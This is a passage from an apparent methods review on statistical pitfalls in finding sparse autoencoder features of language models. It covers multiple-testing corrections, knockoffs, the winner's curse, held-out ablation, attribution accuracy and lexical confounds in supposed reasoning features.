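Holm is barely less strict than Bonferroni here, because after two discoveries it divides the error rate by 29,998 instead of 30,000. Benjamini-Yekutieli divides the 10% false discovery rate by 10.9, which makes it stricter than Bonferroni at 5% for lists of fewer than six features.

With 35 pairs, even Benjamini-Hochberg misses 43 of the 50 relevant features. Finding 80% of the 50 would take about 80 pairs with Benjamini-Hochberg and 121 with Bonferroni. A researcher who tested a single feature chosen in advance would need only 25 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. With two million features and 35 pairs, both procedures would return nothing more than half the time.

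The eight or so features that Benjamini-Hochberg keeps are the top eight of the ranking. Its advantage over a fixed top-k list is that the cutoff depends on the data. If 500 of the 30,000 features were relevant, the cutoff would fall to about 3.17 and the list would grow to about 230 features, 209 of them relevant. Bonferroni would still find only about 5% of the relevant features, or 23.

### Dependence between features

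Benjamini-Hochberg requires a form of positive dependence that holds, for example, for one-sided tests on normally distributed scores with no negative correlations. SAE features are unlikely to meet this condition. A feature for formal language and one for slang, for instance, will tend to be negatively correlated. *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) argues that the test statistics of SAE features plausibly depend on one another in complicated ways.

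Benjamini-Hochberg can exceed its target false discovery rate (FDR) in two-sided tests on correlated normal scores. Dobriban (2026) showed this in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, with a proof that the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Pro found in about 90 minutes. For about twenty years, statisticians had widely believed that the procedure was safe for such tests whatever the correlations. In the counterexample, 96% of the hypotheses are true nulls whose scores share a common random factor. The other 4% are real effects whose scores move against that factor. At certain values of the factor, more of the real effects pass, which loosens the cutoff when the null scores are more likely to be extreme. With a target of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04%.

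That excess is tiny, but other constructions produce larger ones. Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, showed that with a target of 10%, the worst-case false discovery rate is at least 12.1% for two-sided tests and 15.2% for one-sided tests. With a target of 1%, the figures are 1.4% and 1.8%. How much higher the rate can go is an open question. The bound that holds under every kind of dependence is the target multiplied by $H_m$. For 30,000 features and a target of 10%, that bound is 109%, so it provides no guarantee.

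Clustering is a bigger practical problem than an FDR that might be 15% instead of 10%, since few researchers would abandon a list over that difference. If useless features come in groups of near-copies, most lists will contain none of them and an occasional list will contain a hundred. The share of false discoveries can still average 10% across lists, but that average is little help in judging any one list.

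Inaccurate p-values can do even more damage. The cutoff of 4.05 assumes normally distributed scores, but when standard errors are estimated from the same 35 pairs, about four useless features will exceed it on average instead of 0.8. Permutation p-values avoid this assumption, but for a list of eight features, Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% needs p-values of about 0.000027, which takes at least 37,499 shuffles.

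Carlson limits the probability of *k* or more false positives, where the researcher chooses a small *k*, without making assumptions about dependence. With *k* = 1 this is the FWER, and a larger *k* allows more discoveries. The method records whether each SAE feature fires anywhere in a text, compares groups of texts, and sets the cutoff by resampling, which accounts for the actual correlations. The guarantee holds only for large samples. Carlson has in mind hundreds or thousands of texts, so 35 prompt pairs are probably too few.

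### Small real effects in large samples

More data reduces the power problem but also lets features that are only weakly related to the treatment's effect pass Bonferroni. *Exploratory Causal Inference in SAEnce* (Mencattini, Cadei and Locatello, 2025) uses SAE features to discover what a treatment changes in a randomised trial. It proves that if a feature responds even slightly to whatever the treatment changes, it will eventually pass as the sample grows. This is because the feature's expected score increases with the square root of the sample size, while the cutoff depends only on the number of features.

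In the invented example, suppose many features have an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, a tenth of the relevant features' effect, because they overlap slightly with the relevant ones. With about 8,600 pairs, their expected score reaches the Bonferroni cutoff of 4.65, so half of them would pass, and none of those would be a false positive in the statistical sense.

As a remedy, Mencattini and colleagues propose keeping only the strongest significant feature, adjusting for it, and retesting all the others. They repeat this until no feature passes. A feature that responds only because it overlaps with the first one should lose its significance after the adjustment. The null hypothesis in each retest is that a feature adds nothing to the features already chosen, rather than that it is unrelated to the label.

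### Knockoffs

Knockoffs test a similar hypothesis for all features at once. The null hypothesis for a feature is that it carries no information about the label beyond what all the other features carry. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) developed the Model-X version, which requires researchers to know the joint distribution of the features but assumes nothing about how the label depends on them. The paper applied it to genetic data on Crohn's disease, where it made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis.

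The method has three steps.

1. **Construct a copy of every feature.** Researchers generate the copies from the features alone, without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. For normally distributed features with covariance matrix Σ, centred on zero, this formula works:

$$\tilde{X} = X(I - \Sigma^{-1}S) + \text{noise with covariance } 2S - S\Sigma^{-1}S.$$

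Here *S* is a diagonal matrix. The larger its entries, the more the copies differ from the originals.

2. **Compute a difference statistic.** Researchers fit one model that predicts the label from all the originals and copies together. If $\beta_j$ is the weight of feature *j* and $\tilde\beta_j$ that of its copy, the statistic is

$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde{\beta}_j|.$$

3. **Choose the threshold.** Let $N_+(t)$ be the number of features with a statistic of *t* or higher, and $N_-(t)$ the number with a statistic of −*t* or lower. For a target *q*, the threshold τ is the smallest *t* that satisfies

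$$\frac{N_-(t) + 1}{N_+(t)} \le q,$$

and the procedure keeps every feature whose statistic is at least τ.

A feature that adds nothing is interchangeable with its copy, so its statistic is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features at or below −*t* therefore estimates how many useless ones lie at or above *t*. If three features lie at or below −*t* and 40 lie at or above *t*, the estimated false share is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%.

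Because of the added 1, a list at a 10% target must either be empty or contain at least ten features. A search where only about eight features stand out, as in the invented example, would usually return nothing.

### The 129 sentiment features

Enkhbayar applied a Model-X knockoff procedure to features from one layer of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. Estimating the covariance matrix requires more sentences than features, so the study kept only the 512 most active of the 32,768 features. The second step used a logistic regression with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero. At a target of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The threshold formula implies that at most 11 features had statistics of −0.158 or lower.

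The study's own figures suggest that some of the 75% of features that did not pass are relevant, although Enkhbayar takes them all to be noise or spurious correlations. Of the 512 statistics, 332 were positive and 180 were zero or negative. If irrelevant features are equally likely to fall on either side of zero, about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant too, which leaves about 150 relevant features, give or take 20. By the same logic, about 117 of the 129 selected features are relevant, so the threshold probably excluded a few dozen relevant ones. The true number of relevant features may be higher, because a weak but relevant feature can also get a negative statistic.

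Redundancy makes the 75% even harder to interpret. If two features carry the same information about sentiment, neither adds anything to the other, so the null hypothesis is true for both. But neither is noise in the ordinary sense, and ablating both together might have a large effect. Correlated features also reduce the method's power, because the study's version of the construction gives every entry of *S* the same value, limited by the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. Strong correlations therefore force the copies to be almost identical to the originals.

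When a copy gets a larger weight than its original, which makes the statistic negative, the likely reason is chance, because the copy contains no information about the label beyond what the original features contain. The threshold formula uses such cases to estimate the noise. Enkhbayar, whose most negative statistic was −0.445, instead interprets the features with strongly negative statistics as "actively misleading" and says that their copies provide more useful signal.

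Enkhbayar reports, as evidence of a clear separation, that the average statistic of the selected features is 5.4 times the average absolute statistic of the rest. Some of this gap comes from the selection itself. If all 512 statistics were normally distributed noise, the average of the top quarter would still be about twice the average absolute value of the rest. The natural baseline for the ratio is therefore 2 rather than 1, and 5.4 is still evidence of real signal.

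The 10% target depends on the copies being realistic. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, but SAE activations are mostly zero. One of the top ten selected features fires on only 5% of the sentences, while its copy has a different value on practically every sentence. The two columns are easy to tell apart, so the exact swap condition fails. The copies approximately match the features' means and covariances, which may be enough for a logistic regression with thousands of sentences. Candès and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the method tolerates an estimated distribution, but nobody has shown that this holds for data with so many zeros.

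The 10% target limits the average share of false discoveries over many studies, so even with perfect copies it would be wrong to report, as Enkhbayar suggests, that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". The copies are random, and the study used a single seed, so another draw could give a different list. Repeating the procedure with, say, 50 seeds would show which features it selects consistently.

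The labels describe the film reviews, not the model's behavior, so the study can't show that any of the 129 features influences Pythia's output, as Enkhbayar acknowledges. Other corrections also limit false discoveries only among associations, not among causes. Guo and colleagues used Benjamini-Hochberg to choose the 39 features for their prompt about the language of Turkey, and ablating the top-ranked one hardly changed the answer.

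### Stopping when the result looks good

All these procedures assume that researchers decide when to stop without looking at the results. In practice, a researcher may score 35 pairs, find nothing significant, and sample another 35. If she tests a single useless feature at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches, she will get at least one significant result about 19% of the time. If she keeps sampling and testing until she gets one, she is certain to get it eventually.

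Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this for experiments that intervene on a model. The method requires a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of a model's normal behaviour that returns when researchers patch certain activations into a corrupted prompt. With a number of trials *n* fixed in advance, the true average lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

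of the observed average with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow looking after every trial, Asiaee divides the error probability among all possible sample sizes, giving size *n* the share

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

These shares add up to δ, so the intervals for all sample sizes hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ. Researchers can then stop running trials whenever they like, but the intervals are wider. For 2,000 trials and δ = 5%, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

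A second method gives a much narrower interval when the scores vary little. It tests each candidate average with a hypothetical gambler who starts with one dollar and bets repeatedly that the true average is different. If the candidate is correct, the bets are fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 1/δ dollars is at most δ. The interval contains every candidate for which the gambler has not yet reached that amount. In tests on sets of attention heads in GPT-2 Small, the margin after 2,000 trials was about 0.005, compared with 0.070 for the simpler method. For a set of 13 heads, the betting method needed 102 trials to show that patching restored at least 90% of the behaviour on average, while the simpler method needed 1,875.

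Asiaee also tested the intervals under deliberate peeking in a small image classifier, simulating a researcher who looked after every ten trials and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. Across 500 runs per setting, the simple intervals always contained the true value, and those from the betting method met their nominal confidence level.

Researchers who also choose each new intervention based on earlier results need a further adjustment. Asiaee mixes these adaptive choices with random draws from the original distribution and reweights the scores so that their average still reflects that distribution.

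### Scanning many features

An interval that remains valid under peeking is still too optimistic if researchers compute it for many features and report the best. Asiaee's simplest rule for scanning *K* components is to give each an error probability of δ/*K*, which is again the Bonferroni correction. This widens the intervals only slightly. With 2,000 trials per feature, the simple method's margin rises from 0.070 for one feature to 0.077 for 100 and 0.086 for 30,000. The greater burden is the number of model runs, since 30,000 features with 2,000 trials each would require 60 million interventions. Asiaee suggests dropping clearly weak candidates early to reduce this number. The paper's reporting checklist asks researchers either to correct for the number of components or to state that the intervals are optimistic.

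Asiaee also suggests limiting the FDR instead of the FWER. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, by Khera, does this for SAE features. Khera's null hypothesis is that a feature isn't needed. For each feature, Khera compares runs with and without ablation and updates an e-value, which is like the gambler's money. The e-BH procedure then applies Benjamini-Hochberg, using 1 divided by the e-value as the p-value. Unlike ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg, e-BH limits the FDR under any dependence, and researchers can stop at any time.

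On a task where GPT-2 small must identify which of two people receives an object, Khera tested 89 features with a 5% target and kept six. For six features to be kept, each needs an e-value of at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Five of the six have published descriptions that fit the task. Knockoffs with normally distributed copies selected no features on the same data. If Khera used the same threshold formula as Enkhbayar, the knockoffs could not have selected only six, because a 5% target requires selecting at least 20 features if any are selected. The two methods also test different things, since Khera's e-values measure the effect of ablation and knockoffs measure association.

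With either of these corrections, *K* has to be the number of features in the original search. Ablating 100 shortlisted features on the same prompts used to select them, and then correcting for 100 tests, would ignore the other 29,900 features in that search. Correcting for 100 is enough only if the ablations use new prompts.

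## Measuring the selected features again on held-out prompts

Measuring the selected features on new prompts also shows how strong they are. The scores used to select them overstate their effects (the winner's curse). The size of the overstatement can be calculated from the same bell curve as the number of false positives.

### How much selection inflates an effect

Suppose a feature's standardised score *Z* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and the feature makes the list if *Z* exceeds a cutoff *t*. Its expected score, given that it made the list, is

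$$E[Z \mid Z > t] = \mu + \frac{\varphi(t-\mu)}{Q(t-\mu)},$$

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and *Q* is again its upper tail. The second term is the bias. It is close to zero for a feature that would almost always make the list, and large for one that needed luck.

In the invented example with 30,000 features and 35 prompt pairs, a relevant feature has μ = 2.96 and the cutoff for the top 10 is 3.90. The bias is 1.48, so relevant features in the top 10 have an average score of 4.44. Dividing by √35 gives an apparent effect of 0.75 standard deviations, when the true effect is 0.50. Useless features in the top 10 have an average apparent effect of 0.70, so apparent effects hardly distinguish relevant features from useless ones.

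The table gives the apparent effect of a relevant feature for other numbers of pairs.

| Prompt pairs | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| 35 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| 70 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 148 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Even with 148 pairs, when nearly every feature in the top 10 is relevant, the ranking still favours those of the 50 relevant features whose errors happened to raise their scores the most.

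Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. With 35 pairs, the usual 95% interval contains the true effect for 86% of the relevant features in the top 10 and none of the useless ones, which comes to about 74% of the list. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated 90% intervals for the highest-scoring of many candidates. The intervals contained that candidate's true value in 0.9% of datasets when no candidate had an effect, 78% when the signal was moderate and 89% when it was strong.

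A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals enough to fix their average coverage, but not their coverage when the wrong candidate is selected. In another simulation with one real effect, the corrected 90% intervals contained the selected candidate's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when that candidate had no effect.

Geneticists have measured the winner's curse on real data, because they also rank hundreds of thousands of candidates and often repeat their studies. *The projack* re-examined ten of the most significant of 480,000 genetic markers in a psoriasis study. All ten had weaker associations in a larger replication. *An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates* randomly divided data on body mass index into three parts, 100 times. In the rounds where an association reached significance, it was up to five times as strong as it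 was on average. The inflation was below 25% for associations whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower.

### Splitting the prompts

The simplest remedy is to choose features on one set of prompts and measure them on another. Errors on the second set are independent of the selection, so ordinary averages and confidence intervals are valid again. Neufeld and colleagues point out that this holds however informal the selection was, so the method suits researchers who browse features by hand.

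Splitting a small dataset makes relevant features harder to find and confirm, though. If researchers choose the top 10 on 18 of the 35 pairs, the list contains on average about 4 relevant features, down from 8.6. They then have 17 pairs left for measuring the selected features again. Testing ten features at a familywise error rate of 5% requires a score of about 2.58, and a relevant feature reaches that only 30% of the time on 17 pairs. They would therefore confirm about one of the 50.

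It is much better to select on all 35 pairs and generate new ones for the measurement. About 47 new pairs give each relevant feature on the list an 80% chance of passing, if exact effects vary from pair to pair as much as the scores do. Ablating ten features on 47 pairs takes 940 model runs, one for each feature on each completion, plus the runs without ablation. For a rare behaviour, finding 47 new completions that show it may take more work than the ablations.

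In **cross-fitting**, researchers select features on the first half of a dataset and measure them on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. The two halves usually produce different lists of features. In the example, the two top 10s would share about 0.3 relevant features on average. The averaged result therefore estimates how well the selection procedure works, but provides little information about any particular feature.

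Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, compared such corrections in simulated experiments with two treatments. Cross-fitting gave the least biased estimate of the chosen treatment's effect when the treatments' effects were equal or moderately different. When the effects differed a lot, the uncorrected average did best, because the better treatment was nearly always chosen.

They also separate how much the top feature's effect is overstated from how much is lost by picking the wrong feature, which they call regret. Papers about features tend to merge the two. Suppose the top feature has an apparent effect of 0.75 and a true effect of 0.30, while the strongest feature in the dictionary has a true effect of 0.50. The overstatement is 0.45 and the regret is 0.20. No correction to the estimate can reduce the regret. In their simulations, choosing the top feature on all the data without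 any correction gave the lowest regret, which is another reason to keep the original pairs together and collect new ones.

### Shrinking the estimates

When new prompts are hard to get, researchers can pull the apparent effects towards zero. If the true effects follow a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and variance τ, and an estimate $\hat\theta$ has standard error σ, the best guess is

$$\tilde\theta = \frac{\tau}{\tau+\sigma^2}\,\hat\theta + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau+\sigma^2}\,m_0.$$

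*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an estimate needs no further correction for selection, provided the assumed distribution of true effects is right and each new study's effect comes from that distribution. In the invented example, the assumed distribution is badly wrong because 599 of every 600 features have no effect. The variance of the true effects, τ, is about 0.0004 and σ² is 0.029, so the formula shrinks 0.75 to about 0.01.

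Mudd and colleagues add a separate factor for each experiment, so estimates can shrink by different amounts. They tested this on 167 online experiments that Meta had run twice. The average error fell by 21% compared with the uncorrected estimates, and by 12% with the simple formula.

Another approach, Tweedie's formula, makes no assumption about the shape of the true effects:

$$E[\mu \mid z] = z + \frac{d}{dz}\ln p(z),$$

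where *p(z)* is the density of the scores of all features together. It uses the 30,000 scores to work out how much of a high score is probably luck. If *p* were known exactly in the example, the formula would reduce an apparent effect of 0.75 to 0.46. It would reduce 0.66, the cutoff for the top 10, to 0.34. At 0.48, the cutoff for the top 100, only 0.04 would remain, because a feature there is almost certainly useless.

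Researchers have to estimate *p* from the scores, but there are few scores at the top, where they most need the estimate to be accurate. Forde, Hemani and Ferguson (2023), in *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*, tried several ways of stabilising the estimate. They also proposed a bootstrap, which adds fresh noise to every score, ranks the features again, and records how far the new top scores exceed the same features' original scores. Subtracting this excess corrects too little when no feature has a real effect. The best of 30,000 such features scores about 4.1, and the bootstrap would subtract only about 2.9.

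In their simulations and in data on height, body mass index and diabetes, these methods performed similarly. The methods that did poorly correct each genetic variant separately for having passed a threshold.

### Intervals that allow for the selection

One can also keep all the data and compute an interval that accounts for how the feature was chosen. The top feature was chosen because its score *z* exceeded the runner-up's score *l*, so *z* must have come from the part of its distribution above *l*. The interval contains every possible true value for which a score of *z* would be unsurprising, given that the score had to exceed *l*. For a top 10, *l* is the eleventh-highest score.

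The conditional interval depends heavily on the gap between the top two scores. Suppose the top score is 5.0 on 35 pairs, which makes the ordinary 95% interval 0.51 to 1.18 standard deviations. If the runner-up scored 3.0, the conditional interval is 0.44 to 1.18. If the runner-up scored 4.9, it is −5.4 to 1.02. A narrow win is almost as likely for a useless feature as for a strong one, so the data provide very little information about the winner after conditioning on the win. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that such intervals can be infinitely wide on average. Among 30,000 features, the top scores are usually close. The calculation also assumes that the features' errors are independent, but the errors of SAE features are not.

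Neufeld and colleagues review several compromises. In data carving, researchers select features using part of the data but estimate from all of it, conditional on the selection. Carving is strictly more powerful than splitting, but software for it is not readily available. In data thinning, researchers use random noise to split each score into two independent scores, one for selection and one for measurement. This requires normal errors with a known variance. If the features are correlated, the added noise must have the same correlations as the errors, or information leaks from one score to the other. Using new prompts is simpler for most feature studies.

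### What leaks across a careless split

A split protects against luck only if the two sets of prompts are independent. The most common reason they aren't is that they share templates. Suppose researchers write 70 prompt pairs from seven templates and randomly assign them to two halves. Nearly every template will appear in both. If half of the variance of a useless feature's score comes from the template, about five sixths of its lucky average in the first half will reappear in the second. The feature will seem to replicate because both halves include the same chance template effects.

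Each template should therefore be used either to select features or to measure them on held-out prompts, but not both. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) separates templates this way in a test of subject-verb agreement, using prompts built from ten sentence templates, 40 subject words and 20 distracting words. Calibration, feature selection, validation, testing and a final confirmation each use separate templates and words. The separate confirmation set is useful because researchers often look at the test results and then change the layer or the number of features, which turns the test prompts into selection prompts. However, ten templates leave an average of only two per set, so the results may still depend on a few wordings.

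Choosing *k* on all the data is a smaller version of the same error. If researchers try ten values of *k* on the held-out prompts and report the largest effect, they will tend to overestimate it. The bias would be about 1.5 standard errors if the errors were independent, but it is smaller in practice because the feature sets overlap (the top 50 features include the top 40).

Information from the held-out prompts can also leak into the dictionary if the SAE was trained on them. An SAE trained on billions of words of general text will hardly adapt to 35 prompts, but a small one trained on the study's own data might. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* divides its data 60/20/20 between training the SAEs, assigning a concept to each feature, and ablation. The concept is the next token that occurs unusually often where the feature fires. The study counts a feature as supported if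 ablating it damages predictions of that token clearly more than other predictions. This was true of 45% of the 405 selected features it could pair with a control, and 0.5% of the equally active controls. The share of selected features that were supported varied from 24% to 58% between layers and models. A strong association on one part of the data was therefore useful evidence, but more than half of the selected features failed when tested by ablation instead of association.

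### Why the second measurement should be an intervention

Computing the same gradient score on fresh prompts removes luck but keeps the error of the approximation, which tends to recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and Wang write the exact effect of changing an activation by δ as

$$\Delta = g^{\top}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta + \text{smaller terms},$$

where *g* is the gradient and *H* describes how the gradient itself changes. Attribution keeps only the first term.

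For example, suppose a token receives 0.1% of a head's attention, and removing a feature would raise the underlying attention score by 6.9. The token's weight would rise to about 50%. The slope at the starting point predicts a rise of only 0.7 percentage points, and it would make the same error on every similar prompt. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes this saturation and notes that a published list of open problems includes whether the first-order approximation is adequate.

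Estimates for several features at once can have the wrong sign. Guo and colleagues removed two sets of ten features while Gemma-2-9B completed "Italy's most widely spoken language is". The summed gradient estimates predicted that both removals would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely. Actually ablating or steering the features on held-out prompts reveals such errors, as well as features that ranked highly by chance. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also used steering to check their top features.

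### What activation data can't determine

Guo and colleagues ran the broadest test so far of whether discovery scores predict the effects of interventions. They used one SAE at one layer of each of GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The eleven tasks include recalling capitals and occupations, giving antonyms, and adding two numbers. A random split put 7,063 prompts in a selection set and 1,755 in an evaluation set, after ten duplicates were removed. The outcome is the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task.

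Their general proof, which covers the earlier example of two coordinates that always take the same value, shows that activations and outputs alone may not determine even the sign of an intervention's effect. Suppose three prompts produce the activation vectors (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the outputs 1, 2 and 3. The functions $x_1$, $x_1 + 5x_2$ and $x_1 - 5x_2$ all fit these outputs equally well, because $x_2$ is zero on every prompt. All correlations and class-mean differences are the same for the three functions. But adding (0.5, 0.5) to an activation vector changes the output by 0.5 under the first function, 3 under the second and −2 under the third.

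The general proof works the same way. Let *V* be the set of directions along which the activations differ between prompts, and let ζ be any direction at right angles to *V*. If *F* is the true output function and $x_1$ is one observed activation vector, then

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1)$$

agrees with *F* on every prompt. An intervention that adds *u* has an effect that differs by ζ · *u* between the two functions. Unless *u* lies entirely within *V*, some choice of ζ gives the effect any size and either sign.

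Guo and colleagues checked how often this condition applies. They grouped evaluation prompts with the same task, answer and length, and found that typically more than 99.9% of a steering vector's length lay outside the directions seen within a group. This is largely expected because a group has at most eleven prompts, and therefore at most ten such directions, so almost any vector in a space of thousands of dimensions would lie mostly outside them. They don't claim that the same would hold with unlimited prompts. The proof also concerns only what can be determined from the data alone. Researchers who have the network can compute its gradient, which removes the ambiguity for small changes.

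### How well gradients and probes predicted real effects

To compare the two kinds of evidence, Guo and colleagues fitted a linear probe for each feature to predict the outcome from the feature's score on the last token. They then steered by a quarter of a standard deviation. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 features tested and almost exactly the right size, while the probe's slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. The attribution was nearly guaranteed to succeed here, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%.

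Ablating single features is a harder test, and the analysis plan specified it in advance. Among cases with a nonzero effect, the gradient estimate had the right sign in 91% to 97%, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe.

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation of gradient estimate with real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
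| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The probe does worse than chance mainly because it reads only the last token. If a feature is inactive there, the probe predicts no change, and the study counts that as a wrong sign. A later analysis used probes that average over all tokens. These rarely predicted zero, but their sign still differed from the attribution's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average. The gradient's advantage is therefore real but smaller than the main results suggest. On the two Gemma models, the gradient was much better at predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

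### Attribution-selected sets on held-out prompts

Attribution-selected sets had larger effects on held-out prompts, which is the most relevant result for a researcher with a top-k list. Guo and colleagues tested 28 combinations of model and task. In each, they chose up to ten features by each of six rules, then ablated each set on prompts that had not been used to choose the attribution set. They designed this comparison before running it, but after seeing the study's overall results.

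The feature sets selected by attribution had a larger effect than those selected by correlation, a rank test or the probe's slope in all 28 combinations. They had a larger effect than the sets selected by class-mean differences in 24 combinations, and the 95% interval for the average lead excluded zero, but it included zero after a Bonferroni correction for the five comparisons. They had a larger effect in 23 combinations than the sets selected by FDFI, the activation-based method that selected the 39 features for the prompt about Turkey, and the interval for that average lead included zero. On Gemma-2-2B, FDFI's sets had a larger average effect than attribution's, and class-mean differences were level with attribution. Most of attribution's overall lead came from Gemma-2-9B.

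The design of the comparison also favours attribution. The attribution rule picks the ten features whose estimated effects have the largest sum, so they tend to push the answer in the same direction. The other rules ignore the direction of the effect, and features that push in opposite directions partly cancel when the researchers ablate them together. None of the six rules picked equally active features at random, so the result ranks the rules but does not show how far any of them exceeds chance.

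The random split is a further limitation because prompts from one template can end up in both the selection set and the held-out set. All the subtraction problems share a single template. The held-out results therefore show that the effects carry over to new names and numbers, but are weaker evidence that they carry over to new wordings. Guo and colleagues mention that future work should account for clusters of templates.

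### Where the estimates break down

Guo and colleagues also added the larger steering steps after seeing the main results. When a step equalled a feature's highest activation on the evaluation prompts, the attribution was off by more than half for 4% to 24% of the features FDFI had selected, depending on the model. When the step was five times as large, the share was 65% to 74%.

The ranking deteriorated sooner. For each of 28 combinations of model and task, they checked whether the candidate that attribution ranked first also had the strongest steering response per unit of change. It did in all 28 with a step of one standard deviation, in 16 with a step equal to the maximum activation, in 10 at twice the maximum, and in 5 at five times the maximum. Random choice would succeed in about 3. The probe's slope and the FDFI score were near chance throughout, so neither is an alternative for strong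 steering.

Some of the study's predictions about ablating whole sets also failed. One prediction in the plan was that interactions between features would account for most of the approximation error in at least three of the four models, but this held only in Gemma-2-9B. In the other three, most of the error may therefore come from something other than combining features, and ablating features one at a time would not remove it.

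## Real differences that are not the behaviour: confounds and artifacts

Ablation on fresh prompts can show that a feature affects the output, but not that the researchers have named the feature correctly. Suppose they compare step-by-step reasoning with ordinary web text, and one feature fires on the word "wait". If 40% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the web texts contain the word, the feature's class-mean difference is 0.38 times its activation on the word. That difference recurs in every new sample from the same sources, so the feature passes a permutation test, a false discovery rate correction and a held-out check. A feature for longer answers would pass them too.

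To distinguish features that respond to reasoning from those that respond to the word "wait", researchers need texts where only one of the two is present. The simplest control, matched wording, is to write or filter the texts so that "wait" appears equally often in those with and without reasoning, then score the features again. Researchers can match length or topic the same way, but matching only controls for confounds that somebody has thought of.

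### The search for reasoning features

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, also looked for confounds that nobody had listed in advance. Their reasoning texts came from two datasets, one of hard mathematics problems with worked solutions and one of general questions with written-out reasoning. The comparison texts came from the Pile, a large collection of general text. They sampled 1,000 texts from each source, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's *d*:

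$$d_i = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning texts} - \text{mean on other texts}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}.$$

The top 100 features became candidates if their *d* was at least 0.3 and their p-value was at most 0.01 after a Bonferroni correction. The candidates' average *d* ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 in the main experiments. With 1,000 texts per group, 0.68 is about 15 standard errors above zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation. But worked mathematics differs from web text in subject, format and vocabulary as well as reasoning.

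The study covers 22 configurations. Fourteen are combinations of model, layer and dataset for two Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Six more use three other models, and two repeat one combination with a different ranking score.

To test for lexical cues, Ma and colleagues found the tokens that activated each candidate most and inserted a few of them, typically three, into texts without reasoning. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting the tokens at the start or scattering them, and classified each candidate by its largest rise in activation. Adding up the 14 main configurations gives these totals:

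| Rise in activation after inserting tokens | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Large (*d* of 0.8 or more) | 614 (44%) |
| Medium (0.5 to 0.8) | 167 (12%) |
| Small (0.2 to 0.5) | 255 (18%) |
| Negligible | 364 (26%) |

In each main configuration, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small rise. Across all 22 configurations, the range was 43% to 96%. Taking the best of eight attempts hardly inflates these figures, because with 500 texts per condition a rise of 0.2 is more than three standard errors, and fewer than one in a hundred unaffected features would reach it by chance in eight attempts.

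A feature that responds to inserted tokens may also respond to something else. In one configuration of Gemma-3-12B, the insertions raised the candidate features' median activation from 26 to only 69, compared with 144 on reasoning texts, so for many candidates the context probably matters too. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning texts, but a few features with very large activations dominate it.

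Ma and colleagues then took up to 20 of the remaining candidates from each configuration and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, search for counterexamples. Gemini received a feature's top tokens and some texts that activated it, and proposed a pattern the feature might detect. In each round it wrote five non-reasoning texts that fitted the pattern and five paraphrases of reasoning texts, worded to avoid it. A non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of the feature's maximum on reasoning texts, and a paraphrase counted if the activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or ten rounds, and Gemini then classified the feature.

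None of the 248 candidates analysed in the main configurations survived, nor did any of the 126 in the other eight configurations. One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on a solution to sharing 17 sweets between two children. It also fired on a first-person plan for setting an alarm clock, but not on a paraphrase of the solution with the same division and no phrases such as "I need to". Gemini concluded that the feature detects first-person planning language.

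Some of the other counterexamples are less convincing. A plan for setting an alarm clock is arguably a form of practical reasoning. For another feature, the paraphrase of a passage that deliberates about AI ethics is a single statement about biased training data. It keeps the content but drops the deliberation, so a feature for deliberation should not activate on it. The search also allows up to 50 attempts at each kind of counterexample, so even a correct label might fail. Running the same search on features with an undisputed meaning would show how often correct labels fail.

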